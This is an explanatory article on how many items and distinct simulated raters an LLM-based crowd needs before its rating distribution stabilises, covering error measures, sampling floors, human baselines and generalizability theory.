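# How Many Items and Distinct Raters a Simulated Crowd Needs Before Its Rating Distribution Stabilises

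## Simulated crowds, rating distributions and what can be counted

Much of the data used in artificial intelligence consists of people's ratings, such as how offensive a comment is, whether a chatbot's reply is safe, or how difficult a question is. Researchers usually pay crowds of online workers for these ratings. A simulated crowd replaces some or all of the workers with answers from a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to continue a prompt plausibly. To judge a simulated crowd, researchers compare its ratings with those people gave to the same items. The match usually improves with more data, then levels off. The amount of data needed to reach that point and the quality of the match there depend on what researchers count as data and how they measure the match.

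### Why researchers keep the disagreement

For a long time the normal practice was to ask three to five people about each item and keep the majority answer. This discards the level of agreement, so a comment that all five raters find toxic gets the same label as one that only three of the five find toxic. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) criticises majority labels for this reason.

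The loss matters because some of the disagreement is clearly not carelessness. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) had 262 Americans rate 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Yet the average ratings correlated at 0.67 with scores other researchers had collected for the same comments by a different method. Part of the disagreement was also related to the raters' age and race. For the same comment, raters aged 60 to 64 gave scores about 0.31 points higher than raters aged 18 to 25, and Black raters gave scores about 0.18 points higher than Asian raters.

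Some disagreement among raters is noise. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of the field, traces disagreement to the item (an ambiguous sentence), the task (vague instructions, a very fine scale) and the rater, and separates systematic differences from random ones. It cites a finding that people answer inconsistently about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) builds the same distinction into a statistical model, with one term for what a rater believes and another for how reliably the rater expresses it. A human rating distribution reflects both, so a simulated crowd that matched it perfectly would reproduce people's errors as well as their opinions.

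Designers of datasets meant to preserve disagreement still have to decide which disagreement to keep. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings of chatbot conversations because they think social groups legitimately differ about safety. For one part of the dataset, they recruited 123 raters, then removed 19 for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label.

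### How a model stands in for a crowd

The simplest method is repeated sampling. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a 2 on one run and a 4 on the next, and each run can count as one rater. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) re-ran nine management experiments this way, generating as many simulated observations as each human study had. Each simulated participant started with no memory of the others. Raters made this way have no individual identities, so their ratings vary only because the sampling is random. The experimenter can increase or decrease that randomness through the temperature setting.

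Persona prompts add a description of a person: age, education, politics, answers to other questions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, break the process into layers. The model has a default distribution of answers to a question, a profile shifts that distribution, and the crowd is the average over profiles. With N profiles x₁ to x_N, the crowd's probability of giving answer y is

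P(y) = (1/N) × [P(y | x₁) + P(y | x₂) + … + P(y | x_N)].

In the formula, a larger N makes the average cover more kinds of people. But if the model wrongly predicts how a given kind of person answers, a larger N doesn't correct the error, because it enters the average every time that kind of person comes up.

A model can simulate a rater from that person's past annotations instead of a persona. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) infers how a particular annotator behaves from that annotator's earlier labels and explanations. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) report in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* that some entrants in their competition on modelling disagreement put examples of one person's past ratings in the prompt, predicted that person's next rating, and pooled the predictions into a distribution.

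Another approach leaves the language model as it is and trains a small generator beside it. In *CrowdLLM* (Lin, Tian and colleagues, 2025), the generator learns from human ratings how far a person with a given profile tends to depart from the model's answer, and adds that departure to the answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) treats the target as a single number per item, the probability that a person would say yes, which a model can learn to predict directly without simulating individual raters. If a simulator outputs this probability in one step, there is no crowd size to choose.

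### Four counts

Suppose six people rate four comments from 1 to 5, and nobody rates all of them.

| | Ann | Ben | Cho | Dee | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | – | – | – |
| Comment 2 | – | – | – | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Comment 3 | 2 | – | 5 | – | 3 | – |
| Comment 4 | – | 1 | – | 2 | – | 4 |

The table has 4 items, 6 distinct raters, 3 ratings per item and 12 ratings in total. The number of distinct raters can't be worked out from the other three counts, which would be the same if Ann, Ben and Cho had each rated every item or if twelve people had each rated one. It also matters which people the raters are, because Cho's two ratings are both high and Ann's are both low.

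Real datasets differ in just this way.

| Human ratings | Items | Distinct raters | Ratings per item | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness (Pei and Jurgens) | 1,500 | 262 | 8.7 on average | 13,036 |
| Chatbot safety (Aroyo and colleagues), after removals | 350 | 104 | 104 | 36,400 |
| Sarcasm (Leonardelli and colleagues) | 7,036 | 872 | 4 to 6 | 31,984 |
| Paraphrase (Leonardelli and colleagues) | 500 | 4 | 4 | 2,000 |

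The safety and sarcasm datasets have similar total numbers of ratings but are otherwise very different. The safety data show a good deal about how opinion divides on a single conversation, but the sarcasm data show very little about any single reply. The paraphrase data contain 2,000 ratings from only four people.

The papers use N for different quantities. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) use N for the number of items and K for the number of ratings per item, and vary the total N × K from 100 to 50,000, but Korn and Welty's own summary of that work gives this range as the number of items. Lin and colleagues use N for the number of participants, and Wang and colleagues use it for the number of simulated people.

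### Three places to count them

Each of these counts can also refer to any of three sets of ratings: the human ratings that train or tune the simulator, if it needs any; the ratings that the simulator generates; and the human ratings that make up the reference distribution, against which the researcher scores the result.

The meaning of "50 raters" depends on which set it describes. The number of people in the training data limits what a generator can learn about how people differ. The number of simulated raters determines how finely the experimenter has sampled the simulator's own distribution, whether or not that distribution is right. The number of people in the reference data determines how well we can know the target.

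Counts of simulated people and human raters are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues report that error levels off at around 50 to 100 simulated individuals. Korn and Welty advise that a reliable benchmark often needs more than 10 human raters per item, but they were asking how to tell two models apart, not how to reproduce a crowd. Both kinds of people can also appear in a single chart. In one of Lin and colleagues' figures, the horizontal axis shows the number of simulated workers, and each curve represents a different share of human workers in the training data.

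### Four measures of error

Two common measures compare only averages. Let hᵢ be the mean human rating of item i, sᵢ the mean simulated rating, and N the number of items. The mean absolute error (MAE) and the root-mean-square error (RMSE) are

MAE = (1/N) × Σᵢ |sᵢ − hᵢ|

RMSE = √[(1/N) × Σᵢ (sᵢ − hᵢ)²]

RMSE gives large errors more weight than MAE does because it squares each error. If a simulator is off by 0.5 on each of four items, MAE and RMSE are both 0.5. If it is right on three items and off by 2 on the fourth, MAE is still 0.5 but RMSE is 1.

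The other two compare whole distributions. Let pᵢ(k) be the share of simulated raters who give item i the rating k, and qᵢ(k) the share of human raters who do. Total variation distance is half the sum of the gaps:

TVᵢ = ½ × Σₖ |pᵢ(k) − qᵢ(k)|

It equals the share of ratings that would have to change category to turn one distribution into the other, however far they would have to move. Wasserstein distance also takes the distance into account. On a scale from 1 to 5 it is the sum of the gaps between cumulative shares, as *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) computes it for a five-point scale. Write Pᵢ(k) and Qᵢ(k) for the shares of simulated and human ratings at k or below:

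Wᵢ = |Pᵢ(1) − Qᵢ(1)| + |Pᵢ(2) − Qᵢ(2)| + |Pᵢ(3) − Qᵢ(3)| + |Pᵢ(4) − Qᵢ(4)|

The fifth gap is always zero because every rating is 5 or lower. Researchers then average TVᵢ or Wᵢ over items. Moving a tenth of the ratings from 1 to 2 gives a total variation distance and a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 each. Moving them from 1 to 5 instead leaves total variation distance at 0.1 but raises Wasserstein distance to 0.4. Leonardelli and colleagues therefore score ordered scales with Wasserstein distance and unordered categories with Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance.

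Papers do not always use these names in the same way. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita and colleagues) omits the factor of one half from what it calls total variation, so its values are twice those given by the definition above. In a follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), "MAE" is an average gap between label shares and does not involve mean ratings.

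People might split 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent across the five ratings on one item, while every rater in a simulated crowd answers 3.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human share | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Human cumulative share | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Simulated cumulative share | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Simulated minus human | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0 |

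Both means are 3, so the error of the mean is 0. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8, and the total variation distance is 0.6, since 60 per cent of people did not answer 3. The simulation gets a perfect MAE or RMSE on this item, although it reproduces none of the disagreement.

The bottom row shows why. On this scale a mean rating equals 5 minus the sum of the first four cumulative shares, so the gap between two means is the sum of the signed entries in that row, and here they cancel. Wasserstein distance sums their absolute values, so an item's Wasserstein distance can never be smaller than the absolute error of its mean. This gives a check on published tables. In Lin and colleagues' results for product ratings, the Wasserstein distances are well below the MAEs, so the two must be on different scales.

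The example is extreme, but the failure is common. When Zhang and colleagues compared the mean and spread of human answers with those of LLaMA-70B, one of their stronger models, the mismatch in spread accounted for more than 70 per cent of the Wasserstein distance in four of the nine experiments. In one task, about how much stock to order, people's choices covered a wide range while the models repeatedly gave the same few numbers. Comparing spreads alone is not enough either. If 20 per cent of people and 80 per cent of simulated raters say yes to an item, the two variances are identical even though the opinions are reversed. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* uses this case to argue for checking the distribution as well.

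### What "stabilise" can mean

The measures can settle at different crowd sizes because they respond to different faults. For example, if the human distribution is the same as before and known exactly, and each simulated rater independently answers 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of 10, 80 and 10 per cent, the crowd has the right mean but too little spread. With ten simulated raters the expected Wasserstein distance is about 0.61, and adding more raters cannot bring it below 0.60. The expected error of the mean is about 0.11 with ten raters and about 0.04 with a hundred. A researcher tracking only Wasserstein distance would therefore stop at ten raters, even though adding more would still reduce the MAE.

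"Stabilise" can mean that the estimate has become repeatable, so that another sample of the same size would give nearly the same error. It can also mean that the error curve has flattened, so that the average error over many such samples no longer falls as the sample grows. A study with thousands of items and one simulated rater per item can report a very repeatable error that would drop considerably with a second rater. Conversely, the average Wasserstein distance for the crowd in the last example is nearly flat by ten raters, but the error of the mean on a single item can still change noticeably from one draw of ten to the next.

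Neither sense of stability implies accuracy. The crowd that always answers 3 has a Wasserstein distance of 0.8 whether it has one rater or a million. A *faithful* simulator, whose raters answer with the same probabilities as people, has an expected distance of 1.2 with one rater and only overtakes the unvarying crowd at the third, when its distance is about 0.7. Comparing the two with a single simulated rater each would therefore favour the wrong one.

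*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which compares models with human experts in security surveys, reports something like the unvarying crowd. Each model's answer distributions barely changed between runs and still differed from the experts', so the randomness of the draws could not explain the gap. The size of a stable error is most naturally judged against the distance between two samples of people, which is above zero because samples are finite. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) makes that comparison for a questionnaire on belief in a just world. Two halves of the human sample were 0.05 apart in Wasserstein distance, with 95 per cent of splits between 0.02 and 0.09. Across the many model set-ups, the distance from the human answers averaged 0.19, with the middle 95 per cent between 0.04 and 0.36, so some set-ups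 were as close to the human answers as the two human halves were to each other.

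## What sampling theory predicts as raters are added

If two groups of a hundred people from the same population rate a comment, their ratings will rarely split identically. Even a simulated crowd that answered just as people do would therefore differ somewhat from the human ratings. Probability theory gives the expected error for any number of simulated and human raters, and so predicts how the error changes as the simulated crowd grows. It also shows that the error curves of a perfect simulator and a poor one can level off at the same error.

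### The square-root law

Suppose a perfect simulator, meaning one whose ratings come from the same distribution as people's, generates n ratings of one item on a scale from 1 to 5. The reference distribution contains m human ratings, and all the ratings are independent. Let F(k) be the share of the whole human population that would rate the item k or lower, and let P(k) and Q(k) be the corresponding shares among the n simulated raters and the m people. The Wasserstein distance between the two samples is the sum of |P(k) − Q(k)| for k from 1 to 4.

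Each person rates the item k or lower with probability F(k). The share Q(k) among m people therefore has mean F(k) and variance F(k)[1 − F(k)]/m. The simulated share P(k) has the same mean and a variance of F(k)[1 − F(k)]/n. The difference between two independent quantities has a variance equal to the sum of theirs, so P(k) − Q(k) has mean zero and standard deviation

√(F(k)[1 − F(k)]) × √(1/n + 1/m).

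The last step turns this standard deviation into an average absolute gap, and it is an approximation. With enough raters the difference is close to normally distributed, and a normal variable with mean zero lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from zero. Adding up the four scale points gives the square-root law:

expected W ≈ c × √(1/n + 1/m), where c = √(2/π) × Σₖ √(F(k)[1 − F(k)]).

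The four gaps are correlated, since a rater who answers 1 counts towards all four cumulative shares. Their expected values can still be added to get the expected value of the sum, because this rule holds even for correlated terms.

The constant c reflects how divided people are. It is zero if everyone gives the same answer and highest on this scale, at about 1.60, if half the population answers 1 and the other half 5. On the item from the previous section, people split 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent, so the cumulative shares are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. The four square roots are about 0.30, 0.46, 0.46 and 0.30, which gives a c of 1.21.

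The error of the mean rating follows the same law. If σ is the standard deviation of people's ratings on the item, the gap between the simulated and human means has a standard deviation of σ × √(1/n + 1/m). This is the RMSE over many similar items, and the formula is exact for any sample size. The MAE is about 0.80 times as large, again because the gap is approximately normally distributed. On this item σ is about 1.10, so a perfect simulator would have the following errors.

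| Human ratings (m) | Simulated ratings (n) | Wasserstein distance | RMSE of the mean | MAE of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 20 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 100 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 9 | unlimited | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Pei and Jurgens collected about nine ratings per item for their offensiveness data. With nine human ratings per item, the Wasserstein distance never falls below about 0.40, however many raters the experimenter simulates. Only more human ratings can lower this sampling floor, c/√m.

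The number of human ratings also determines where the curve flattens. For any item with m human ratings and n simulated ones, a perfect simulator's error is √(1 + m/n) times its floor. Getting within 5 per cent of the floor takes roughly ten times as many simulated ratings as human ones, or 88 if nine people rated the item and 976 if a hundred did. If a simulated crowd stops improving at around 90 raters, the reason may therefore be only that nine people rated each item.

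Adding items also leaves the floor unchanged, but it makes the average error more repeatable. Over 1,500 items like this one, a perfect simulator with unlimited raters would have an MAE of 0.29 when measured against the ratings of nine people per item, with a standard error of about 0.006. That standard error assumes that errors on different items are independent, which fails when the same harsh or lenient people rate many of the items.

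### How the three measures are related

The ratio of 0.80 between MAE and RMSE depends on the gaps being normally distributed and centred on zero. If a simulator rates every item half a point too high and there is little noise, the two measures are nearly equal. If some items divide people more than others, the ratio falls below 0.80, because squaring gives extra weight to the most contentious items.

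A ratio of MAE to RMSE of 0.80 doesn't show that a simulator is unbiased, because biases that vary from item to item can also follow a bell curve. In the offensiveness results of Lin and colleagues, a language model prompted without personas had an MAE of 0.86 and an RMSE of 1.08, which is a ratio of 0.80. Their own simulator had an MAE of 0.45 on the same task, so noise in the human ratings can't explain all of the 0.86.

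Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the gap between the two means. This follows from a general theorem in *One-Dimensional Empirical Measures, Order Statistics, and Kantorovich Transport Distances* (Bobkov and Ledoux, 2020). Under the theorem, the distance equals the largest difference between the two distributions in the average of any function that never changes faster than the rating itself. The rating is one such function, and the difference in its average is the gap between the means.

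The Wasserstein distance equals the absolute difference in means when one set of ratings can be turned into the other by moving ratings only up the scale or only down it, which is always possible on a yes/no question. Otherwise the Wasserstein distance is larger. On the worked item, a perfect simulator's expected Wasserstein distance is about 1.4 times its MAE at every crowd size, so a simulator with a Wasserstein distance of 0.40 and an MAE of 0.29 has not done worse on Wasserstein distance.

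### How far to trust the formula

The square-root law is an approximation, but an upper bound of the same form holds at every sample size. Bobkov and Ledoux compare a sample of n ratings with the exact distribution it came from, which corresponds to a perfect simulator and an unlimited number of human ratings. They prove that the expected distance is at most J/√n, where J is the sum of √(F(k)[1 − F(k)]) over the scale points. The bound follows because the average absolute size of a quantity with mean zero is never larger than its standard deviation. The same argument works for two samples of n and m ratings, with √(1/n + 1/m) in place of 1/√n. For the worked item, J is 1.52, and the bound is about a quarter higher than the estimate from the normal approximation.

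They also prove that the expected distance is at least the average distance of ratings from their median, divided by 2√2 × √n. On the worked item, this puts the error between 0.28/√n and 1.52/√n. Both bounds shrink at the same rate, so with independent draws the error can't fall faster than 1/√n unless everyone gives the same rating. Halving the error takes four times as many ratings. For quantities without an upper limit, such as incomes, the error can fall much more slowly. This doesn't happen with rating scales because J is limited, and on a five-point scale it cannot exceed 2.

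Sommerfeld and Munk (2016), in *Inference for empirical Wasserstein distances on finite spaces*, study the distance between two samples, of sizes n and m, on a scale with finitely many points. They prove that when both samples come from the same distribution, the distance divided by √(1/n + 1/m) converges to a fixed distribution as n and m grow. On an ordered scale, this limit is a sum of absolute values of normal variables, one for each step of the scale, and its average is c. The number of scale points affects c but not the rate at which the distance shrinks. In simulations comparing one sample with a known distribution, they found the limit a good approximation even for small samples, the smallest being ten observations.

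For small human samples there is an exact check. Elezović (2026), in *Local binomial expansions with an Appell shift, and the mean absolute deviation*, starts from a formula of Abraham de Moivre's for the average absolute error of a count. If X counts the successes in m trials with probability p, and ν is mp rounded up to a whole number, then

average of |X − mp| = 2ν(1 − p) × (probability that X = ν).

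Dividing by m gives the exact error of one cumulative share when the simulated side is unlimited. With nine people, the four exact errors on the worked item sum to 0.404, compared with 0.403 from the square-root law. This close agreement is partly luck, because the normal approximation is slightly too high at cumulative shares of 0.1 and 0.9 and slightly too low at 0.3 and 0.7, and these differences nearly cancel.

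The normal approximation gets worse as a cumulative share approaches 0 or 1. If only 1 per cent of people would rate an item at or below some point, the exact average error at that point with nine raters is 0.018, but the normal formula gives 0.026. The formula can therefore overstate the floor for items on which nearly everyone agrees, such as comments that hardly anyone finds offensive.

The formula is also inaccurate when both samples are tiny. With one simulated rating and one human rating, the expected distance on the worked item is the average difference between two people's answers, 1.20, but the formula gives 1.71. With five simulated and nine human ratings, the exact figure is 0.66 and the formula gives 0.67, so for this item the error shrinks quickly as ratings are added.

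De Moivre's formula also gives an upper limit, for any item, on the expected distance of a perfect simulator with unlimited raters. With nine human ratings on a five-point scale, the limit is about 0.55, reached when people split evenly between 1 and 5. If a large simulated crowd's average distance over many items levels off well above 0.55, part of the error must come from the simulator.

### When the simulator is wrong

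Now let the simulator have its own distribution, with cumulative shares G(k). The residual mismatch is the Wasserstein distance between the two true distributions:

D = Σₖ |G(k) − F(k)|.

At each scale point k, the gap P(k) − Q(k) now has mean G(k) − F(k) and variance G(k)[1 − G(k)]/n + F(k)[1 − F(k)]/m. Adding simulated ratings shrinks the first variance term and adding human ratings shrinks the second, but neither changes the mean.

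For the error of the mean rating, the parts combine neatly. If b is the simulator's bias, and σₛ and σₕ are the standard deviations of simulated and human ratings, the average squared error is

RMSE² = b² + σₛ²/n + σₕ²/m.

With unlimited simulated ratings, the RMSE levels off at √(b² + σₕ²/m). For Wasserstein distance, the normal approximation gives only bounds on the plateau, which is at least the larger of D and the sampling floor and at most their sum.

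Suppose a simulator never uses the ends of the scale and answers 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 per cent. Its cumulative shares differ from people's by 0.1 at each of the four points, so D is 0.40. One researcher tests a perfect simulator against nine people per item, and another tests this narrow one against a hundred.

| Simulated ratings | Perfect simulator, 9 people | Narrow simulator, 100 people |
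|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| unlimited | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Both curves flatten at 0.40, but the first researcher needs more human ratings and the second needs a better simulator. The height of the plateau doesn't show which problem a researcher has. The narrow simulator has the lower error at every finite crowd size because its ratings vary less, which reduces sampling error. If the second researcher had only nine people per item, the narrow simulator would level off at 0.49, well below the 0.80 given by adding the floor to the mismatch.

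How quickly a curve flattens is also misleading. Against a hundred people, the narrow simulator is within 5 per cent of its plateau after about 30 ratings, while a perfect one needs the 976 mentioned above. Once the mismatch is much larger than the noise, reducing the noise further barely changes the total. An early plateau is therefore reason to suspect a large mismatch, not a sign of a good simulator. The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' finding that error settles at around 50 to 100 simulated people.

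MAE and RMSE would not reveal this fault, just as they did not reveal the crowd that always answers 3. With enough raters, the narrow simulator's RMSE falls to the same minimum as a perfect simulator's.

Lin and colleagues prove a theorem about the mean rating in which the error has a similar make-up. They build a confidence interval around the average simulated answer, designed to contain the true average human answer. Its half-width is

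ε₀ + z × √(η/N + σ_δ²/N + σ_r²/n).

Here N is the number of simulated raters and n is the number of human responses to the item in the training data. The number z sets the confidence level, η measures the randomness of the language model, σ_δ² is the variance of the personal departures that the generator adds, and σ_r² is the variance of the differences between people's ratings and the simulated ones. The terms under the root shrink as N and n grow, but the tolerance ε₀ does not.

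ε₀ is an upper limit on the root-mean-square difference between each person's rating and the simulated counterpart's. It therefore includes ordinary disagreement between individuals, which makes it a much cruder quantity than the residual mismatch. If a perfect simulator of the worked item drew its ratings independently of the people it stood in for, its residual mismatch would be zero, but its ε₀ would have to be about 1.55 points. The theorem shows that the interval stops shrinking once there is enough data, but the width at which it stops is a poor measure of how wrong the simulator is.

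### Comparing people with people

A human-against-human baseline separates the two explanations for a plateau. The researcher replaces the n simulated ratings with ratings from n other people and measures their distance from the same m human ratings. If the simulator is perfect, its ratings are statistically indistinguishable from those of the other people, so both sets have the same expected distance from the m human ratings. This holds at every sample size and needs no normal approximation.

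In the first case in the table, a hundred other people would be about 0.42 away from the nine people, the same distance as the perfect simulator, so the researcher would know that the simulator did not cause the gap. In the second case, a hundred other people would be about 0.17 away from the reference group, while the narrow simulator is 0.41 away.

Comparisons between a simulator and people must use the same sample sizes as comparisons between groups of people. With nine people per item, a researcher might split them into groups of four and five, whose expected distance on the worked item is 0.77. A perfect simulator with unlimited raters scores 0.40 against all nine, so it would look about twice as good as people only because both sides of the comparison have more ratings. A fair test would compare four simulated ratings with the group of five people.

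Subtracting the baseline from the simulator's score underestimates the mismatch, D, on average, or at best matches it. *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples* (Papp and Sherlock, 2022) proves this for a version of the distance that squares how far each rating moves, and the argument carries over to the ordinary version. The simulated ratings can be paired with the other people's ratings so that the two in a pair differ by D on average, so swapping one set for the other changes the distance to the reference group by no more than D on average.

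The raw score tends to overestimate the mismatch, because sampling noise can only raise the expected distance above D. The mismatch therefore lies between the expected raw score minus the human baseline and the expected raw score itself. With a hundred ratings on each side, the narrow simulator's expected score is 0.405 and the human baseline is 0.171, which puts the mismatch between 0.234 and 0.405. Its true value is 0.40. In a real study both scores are estimates, so these bounds are also uncertain, though averaging over many items reduces the uncertainty.

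A score no worse than the human baseline is weak evidence that a simulator matches people, especially with few raters. With five simulated ratings and nine human ones, the narrow simulator's expected distance is 0.61, compared with 0.66 for five real people. The simulator has the lower distance only because its ratings vary less, and this advantage disappears with a larger crowd. At 20 ratings, the simulator scores about 0.53 and real people would score 0.49. A clear excess over the baseline shows that a simulator is wrong, but the absence of one shows little unless the samples are large enough to reveal a mismatch that would matter.

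Papp and Sherlock offer a partial remedy, a corrected squared distance. It overestimates if the first distribution is, in a particular sense, more spread out than the second, and underestimates if it is less spread out. Simulated crowds often vary too little, as Zhang and colleagues found in several of their management experiments, so the corrected distance would probably be too low for such crowds. The theorem also assumes continuous distributions, so it is only a guide for five-point ratings.

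The baseline can also serve as a formal test. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) describes the distance between two samples as a sensible statistic for testing whether they come from the same distribution. Researchers often estimate uncertainty with the ordinary bootstrap, drawing new samples of the original size, with replacement, from the existing ratings and measuring the spread of the results. Sommerfeld and Munk show that this method is unreliable for Wasserstein distance, because an absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, which is the distance between two identical distributions. Drawing samples much smaller than the original ones avoids the problem.

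A test of equality can be too strict to be useful, because with enough ratings it will reject any imperfect simulator, even one that is wrong by a trivial amount. Sommerfeld and Munk met a similar difficulty with gut bacteria, where even two samples from the same person at different times typically differ by more than chance. They instead tested whether the distances between people were larger than the distances within one person, using four samples from each of three people, and found that they were. For simulated crowds, the equivalent test is whether the simulator is further from one group of people than a second group is, with the second group drawn from, say, another week or another recruitment site.

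The floor also depends on whom the human ratings are meant to represent. Wang and colleagues defined their target as a particular set of respondents and drew their human baseline from the same set, so the baseline had to approach zero as it included more of them. Zero is the right floor for that purpose. Anyone who wants to generalise to a wider public has to treat the respondents as a sample, which puts the floor above zero.

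Their smallest dataset covers the attitudes of 150 social media users to the collapse of a coffee company's share price, in five categories. They score it by total variation distance. The square-root law has the same form for this measure, but the constant is ½ × √(2/π) × Σ √(p[1 − p]), where p is the share of each category. If the 150 users were a random sample of a larger public, even a perfect simulation of that public would differ from them by about 0.06 on average.

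## Why more items cannot replace more distinct raters

The square-root law holds only if every rating is an independent draw. Ratings are not independent when the same simulated people rate a whole dataset, because a persona that produces a harsh rating of one comment tends to produce harsh ratings of the others. Even if five personas rated a hundred thousand comments, the average would still depend on how harsh those five happened to be.

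### An error in four parts

Take one simulated rating and subtract the average rating that the whole human population would give the same item. For rater r on item i, a simple model writes the difference as

error = b + aᵢ + sᵣ + eᵢᵣ.

Every rating contains the constant bias, b. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies Rasch measurement, which estimates each rater's severity, to language models and finds that they differ systematically from people. If a model is harsh in general, adding personas doesn't remove that bias, because the same model produces all their answers.

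The item error, aᵢ, is the model's mistake about one item, and all its simulated raters share it. If the model misses the sarcasm in a comment, its personas will mostly miss it too. Such errors can be large. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared people's average answers to 133 survey questions with the average answers GPT-4.1 gave when prompted with detailed personas. The correlation was 0.77, which leaves about 40 per cent of the variation in the human averages unexplained. Around 800 people answered each question, so sampling noise can account for very little of that.

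The severity, sᵣ, is one rater's tendency to rate everything high or low, and the noise, eᵢᵣ, is whatever remains. The model assumes that item errors, severities and noise are independent and average zero. A simulator that only re-samples a single prompt has no severities because its raters have no identities. Any harshness in the prompt is part of b.

Averaging k raters on an item leaves the constant bias and the item error alone, but divides the variance of the other two parts by k. With an exact human reference,

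RMSE² = b² + σ_item² + (σ_rater² + σ_noise²)/k.

Suppose the bias is 0.2 points and the standard deviations are 0.4 for item errors, 0.6 for severities and 0.8 for noise. Then RMSE² is 0.20 + 1/k.

| Raters per item | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 | unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE over items | 1.10 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Adding items does not change the expected squared error or the sampling floor. It only makes the measured RMSE more precise, and even this gain is partial when the same five raters rate every item. The average severity of five raters varies between crowds with a standard deviation of 0.27, and adding items does not reduce this variation. With unlimited items, the RMSE settles at about 0.71 if the five raters are one standard deviation harsher than the average crowd, and at about 0.54 if they are one standard deviation more lenient. Either figure would be very precise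 for those five raters but a poor estimate for crowds of five in general.

### The standard error of the estimated bias

A researcher who wants to know whether a simulator is too harsh overall can average its errors over all items and raters. If every item gets the same number of ratings and every rater gives the same number, the standard error of that average is

√(σ_item²/N + σ_rater²/R + σ_noise²/T),

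where N is the number of items, R the number of distinct raters and T the total number of ratings. More items reduce the contribution of item errors, more distinct raters reduce that of severities, and either reduces the noise.

| Items | Distinct raters | Raters per item | Total ratings | Standard error of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 500 | 0.274 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.269 |
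| 100 | 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 500 | 5 | 500 | 0.060 |

Using ten times as many items barely changes the first standard error, and unlimited items would only bring it down to 0.268. With an error that large, the researcher could not be confident of the sign of a true bias of 0.2. Collecting the same 5,000 ratings from 50 raters cuts the standard error by almost two-thirds.

The design in the last row does even better with a tenth of the ratings, because five new raters rate each item. In that design, adding items does help, because each item brings new raters. Recruiting a new person costs money, which is one reason human raters usually rate many items each. Using a new persona costs little more than reusing an old one, so someone running a simulated crowd rarely has to use the designs in the first two rows. New personas help only to the extent that they differ, and if their severities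 are correlated, the effective number of raters is below R.

Ignoring severity also makes confidence intervals too narrow. Suppose the researcher computes a 95 per cent interval for the bias from the spread of the item averages, treating the items as the only source of uncertainty. With five shared raters and 100 items, the interval would contain the true bias about 30 per cent of the time. With 1,000 items, that would fall to about 10 per cent, because the extra items narrow the interval without reducing the error from the raters.

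*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports this pattern in language models that judge other models' answers. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, the coverage of ordinary confidence intervals fell as the number of items grew. On a safety benchmark with three judges, differences between the judges accounted for 44 per cent of the variance, and prompt wording for less than half a per cent. The same problem arises with human raters. Pandita and colleagues found that significance tests need larger budgets when the resampling accounts for who rated what.

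### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers developed this way of splitting error to study test scores. Older test theory treated a score as a true score plus a single error term. Generalizability theory gives each source of error, such as the questions, the examiners or the day of the test, its own variance, called a variance component. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, identify a 1963 article by Lee Cronbach and two colleagues as the first on the theory. Most researchers associate the theory with a 1972 monograph from the same group, though Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, say its origins could go back to the 1920s.

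The method starts with a generalizability study, which estimates the components from a sample of scores. A decision study then predicts a proposed test's error by dividing each component by the number of questions, examiners or both that the test would average over. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, gives the variance of an overall mean when every person answers every question. If rated items replace the persons and simulated raters replace the questions, this variance equals the square of the standard error above for a crowd in which every rater rates every item.

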